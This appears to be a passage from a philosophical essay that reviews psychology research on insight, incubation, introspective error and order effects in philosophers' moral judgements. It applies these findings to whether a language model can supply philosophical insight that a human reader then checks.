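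In *The Art of Thought* (1926), Graham Wallas used reports like this one to divide creative thinking into four stages. In preparation, the thinker works on the problem deliberately. In incubation, he leaves it alone. In illumination, the idea comes to him, and in verification, he checks it. Only the third stage of Poincaré's discovery took place on the omnibus. Poincaré held that unconscious work is fruitful only if conscious work comes before and after it. His discovery therefore took a lot of reasoning, and at most one idea in it came to him without reasoning.

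The story is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Poincaré published it more than 25 years after the event, and people probably forget sudden ideas that failed more readily than ones that worked. He admitted that the feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, and that he found this out only when he tried to write the proof. Bertrand Russell had a similar experience in philosophy. In 1894, on his way back from buying tobacco in Cambridge, he suddenly became convinced that the ontological argument, which derives God's existence from the concept of God, was sound, but he later decided that it was not.

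### Breaks from a problem

Experiments give some support to Wallas's second stage. Typically, one group works on a problem without interruption, while another works for the same total time but takes a break in the middle. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 such studies and found that breaks helped a little, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so an average person who took a break would do better than about 61% of the people who didn't. Breaks helped more after longer preparation, and less when people spent them on a demanding task.

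This doesn't show that the mind keeps reasoning during the break. People may forget a wrong approach they were stuck on, or come across something that reminds them of the answer. Forgetting a wrong approach isn't reasoning in either sense. But the finding about preparation fits Poincaré's view that a break does little for someone who hasn't worked on the problem first.

### Feeling close to a solution

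Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can feel an insight coming. They gave students algebra problems and short puzzles, with four minutes for each. In one puzzle, the water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover the whole lake on day 60, and the question is when they cover half of it. Every 15 seconds, the students marked a line between "cold" and "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer.

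The students' ratings rose gradually as they approached the solution to an algebra problem, but on the puzzles the ratings mostly stayed low until the answer came. The students were also bad at predicting which puzzles they would solve. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured this with a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones, and found it was 0.40 for algebra but only 0.08 for the puzzles. The group's overall success rate on a puzzle predicted whether a particular student would solve it much better, with a correlation of 0.77. On average the students expected to solve 59% of the puzzles but solved 34%.

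The ratings measure how close people felt, which may differ from how close they were. Someone could make steady progress without noticing and then report a sudden jump. The pattern also doesn't always appear. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe had people work out how magicians did their tricks. The participants said they had solved 29% of the tricks by insight, but their ratings of closeness were no different for those tricks than for the others.

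A sudden answer can also be reasoning in the full sense. If a patch of lilies doubles daily and fills a lake on day 60, it covers half the lake on day 59. A student may see this all at once and still take the doubling as her reason for the answer, much like Boghossian in his example of instantly inferring that the streets are wet. So speed and surprise alone are poor evidence that someone didn't reason.

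### Whether sudden answers are more often right

In 2016, Carola Salvi and colleagues compared answers that people said came suddenly with answers they said they worked out in steps. The sudden answers were right more often on four kinds of puzzle, including anagrams and word associations. Others have since found the same. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 400 people looked for a word that goes with three others, as "apple" goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce". They were right 63% of the time when they reported an insight and 38% when they reported working in steps.

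Working in steps can still be worthwhile even if insights are more often correct. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* explains that Salvi and colleagues think an insight arrives complete or not at all, whereas someone working in steps can be halfway through when time runs out and then guess. Suppose each method finds the answer to 40 out of 100 puzzles. Someone working in steps guesses at another 30 and gets three right, so 43 of her 70 answers are correct, or 61%. Someone who waits for insights gives five wrong answers and leaves the rest blank, so 40 of his 45 answers are correct, or 89%, but he has solved three fewer puzzles.

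People also judge for themselves whether they reached an answer by insight, usually after giving the answer. They may be more inclined to call it an insight if it seems obviously right. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) had participants rate their surprise, pleasure, confidence and feeling of discovery on continuous scales, which is better than having them choose between two labels. On puzzles designed to produce insight, correct answers still came with a stronger feeling of insight than wrong ones.

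The feeling therefore seems to carry some information. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) suggest that it works like a chess master's intuition about a move, which is a quick judgement based on experience that he can't put into words. If so, it should be most reliable in subjects where people often find out whether they were right, which philosophers seldom do.

### Making a claim feel like a discovery

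The feeling of discovery from solving a puzzle can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed 300 people statements in which one word was sometimes scrambled. For example, participants had to unscramble "ithlium" to read that lithium is the lightest metal. They rated statements as truer if they had solved an anagram in them, although solving it gave them no evidence for the statement. This happened even when the statements were false, and the effect was strongest when the solution had come with a feeling of discovery.

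*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* extended this to claims closer to philosophy, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. The effect appeared again and was directly replicated. People who solved an anagram rated the claim truer than those who failed, possibly because people who already believe a claim find its missing word more easily. That would not explain why adding an anagram raised the ratings. In a second experiment, the feeling of discovery made a claim seem truer only if people had it while reading the claim, but the difference between the two timings was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether timing matters.

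People can even have a feeling of insight about a wrong answer. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, participants became familiar with a theme and then saw an anagram that seemed to spell a word on that theme but didn't. Many gave the wrong word with a feeling of insight, though a weaker one than for correct answers. *The Aha! Glow* looked at creative tasks that, like many philosophical questions, have no single right answer, and found that the feeling biased people's judgements of how good their ideas were.

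These results weaken one kind of evidence needed to support the first premise of the separation claim. A philosopher who says that a model's essay gave her a flash of understanding may have had the feeling without understanding the argument. To find out, one would have to ask her to explain the new argument in her own words and apply it to another case, as Hills requires.

### Wrong about the causes

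In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier in which participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

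Fewer than a third of the participants mentioned the hint, a moving cord, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a professor of psychology, said that he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys in trees. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help anyone. These participants all credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

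In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. But the students gave other reasons, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. In another experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Claude's claim that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 can naturally be read the same way.

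They admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that philosophers and psychologists have drawn too much from the stocking study, because they are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to tell us. The argument has some merit. A shopper may know that the last pair seemed softest to her and still be wrong about why, because she doesn't realize that its position made it seem so.

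Someone who reasons in the full sense reaches a conclusion *because* of the premises, but people are sometimes wrong about why they reached a conclusion. So when a philosopher says that an argument led her to her view, that doesn't prove it did.

### Philosophers judging trolley cases

Even professional philosophers, who spend their careers examining reasons, can be influenced by the order in which they read moral cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save them only by pushing a man into its path. People who read Push first tend to call it wrong and then judge Switch about as harshly, while those who read Switch first tend to accept it and still condemn Push. The order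 is no reason to judge either case differently, but it influenced philosophers as much as anyone else.

The researchers also asked about the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted it if they read Switch first, but only 46% if they read Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the gap widened to 70% versus 28%. Ethics specialists with a doctorate shifted about as much as the others on average, from 62% to 29%. Schwitzgebel proposes that many philosophers judged the cases first, influenced by the order, and then chose a principle to justify their judgements.

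A larger study supports only part of this. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad if Switch came first, and 45% if Push came first. Philosophers were again no more consistent than the rest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order influenced them just as much. This time, however, the order had no detectable effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% against 62%).

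The finding about cases is fairly solid, but the finding about principles is not. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, call the question of philosophers' expertise "anything but settled". In their study of five biases, ethicists were subject to some of them but did slightly better than other people in certain cases. Philosophers writing a paper, unlike those answering a questionnaire, may compare the two cases for months and hear objections from colleagues. The instability that the experiments found in philosophers' first judgements may therefore not extend to their finished arguments.

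### Insight as ordinary thought

The psychologist Robert Weisberg doubts that insight is a special process. He thinks people solve these puzzles by ordinary thinking, mostly by building on what they already know and learning from failed attempts. In the nine-dot problem, people have to connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Psychologists used to think people would suddenly see the solution once they realised the lines could go outside the square. In 1981, Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that the lines could do so, and most of them still couldn't solve it.

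Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that the nine-dot problem might need an insight and several further steps. Metcalfe and Wiebe therefore chose puzzles that needed as little as possible beyond the insight. But Weisberg could object that the solution to a one-step puzzle will feel sudden however people reach it, because there is hardly anything to notice along the way.

Another test is to have people put their thoughts into words. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that people solved fewer insight puzzles when they stopped to describe how they were trying to solve them, but describing their thoughts didn't hurt their performance on ordinary logic problems. This suggests that insight relies on processes that people can't report. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, consider this effect a way to decide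 between the two views, but they also see a methodological problem in determining whether it has occurred. In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Weisberg found that thinking aloud didn't hurt performance on another classic puzzle, attaching a candle to a wall with a box of tacks. Someone who finds that the tacks won't hold the candle may start looking for a support and then notice that the box would make a shelf, which would look like a flash of insight to anyone who saw only that last step.

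In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, Ammalainen and Moroshkina (2022) gave people hints that they couldn't report afterwards. A helpful hint raised the odds that someone would describe a correct solution as sudden by a factor of 1.87. The hint had supplied part of the answer, and because people hadn't noticed this, the rest seemed to come suddenly. This is roughly what one would expect if solutions often feel sudden because people don't notice what led to them.

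Neither view supports the stronger version of the separation claim, because both allow for intermediate steps. Weisberg thinks these are ordinary steps that people overlook. His opponents think they are unconscious, but unconscious steps may still depend on one another's content, which would make them reasoning in the thin sense. The weaker version gets more support. If Poincaré was thinking about something else when his idea about non-Euclidean geometry came to him, it is hard to see in what sense he took any premise to support it at that moment.

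### Having an idea and checking it

Suppose Poincaré had been talking to a mathematician on the omnibus and had told him the idea at once. The listener might have seen immediately why it was true and learned a great deal. Poincaré would then have given someone an insight before checking it himself, so the checking doesn't have to come first or be done by the person who had the idea. This still wouldn't be a clear case of illumination without reasoning, because Poincaré had spent two weeks thinking hard beforehand.

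Mathematicians have sometimes divided the work, with one finding results and another checking them. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent G. H. Hardy in Cambridge pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Many of the formulas were new and correct, but some of his claims about prime numbers were false. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction that he couldn't explain coherently. Ramanujan had certainly reasoned, but he was much better at finding formulas than at proving them. Hardy could prove or refute formulas he would never have thought of.

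Having ideas and checking them seem to call for different abilities. People are more likely to have a good idea if they know a great deal and connect things that others keep apart, and a false start does little harm. Checking an idea requires noticing when a premise doesn't support the conclusion, even if the conclusion feels certain. It occurred to Russell in an instant that the ontological argument is sound, but he took years to find out what was wrong with it. A language model could therefore be good at suggesting objections and bad at judging them, which would fit Cooper and colleagues' results.

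A defender of the separation claim can use this difference to argue that a model only has to supply the idea, and that a competent reader can check it. Her opponent can reply that checking is what makes an idea an insight, so a reader who does all of it has done the philosophy herself. But people rarely do all their own checking either. Trouche and Mercier's participants rejected many of their own arguments when they thought the arguments were someone else's, and philosophers send drafts to colleagues because other people notice mistakes the author missed. If an author can have an insight that her colleagues helped to check, it would be odd to deny that a model's idea was illuminating merely because someone else had to check it.
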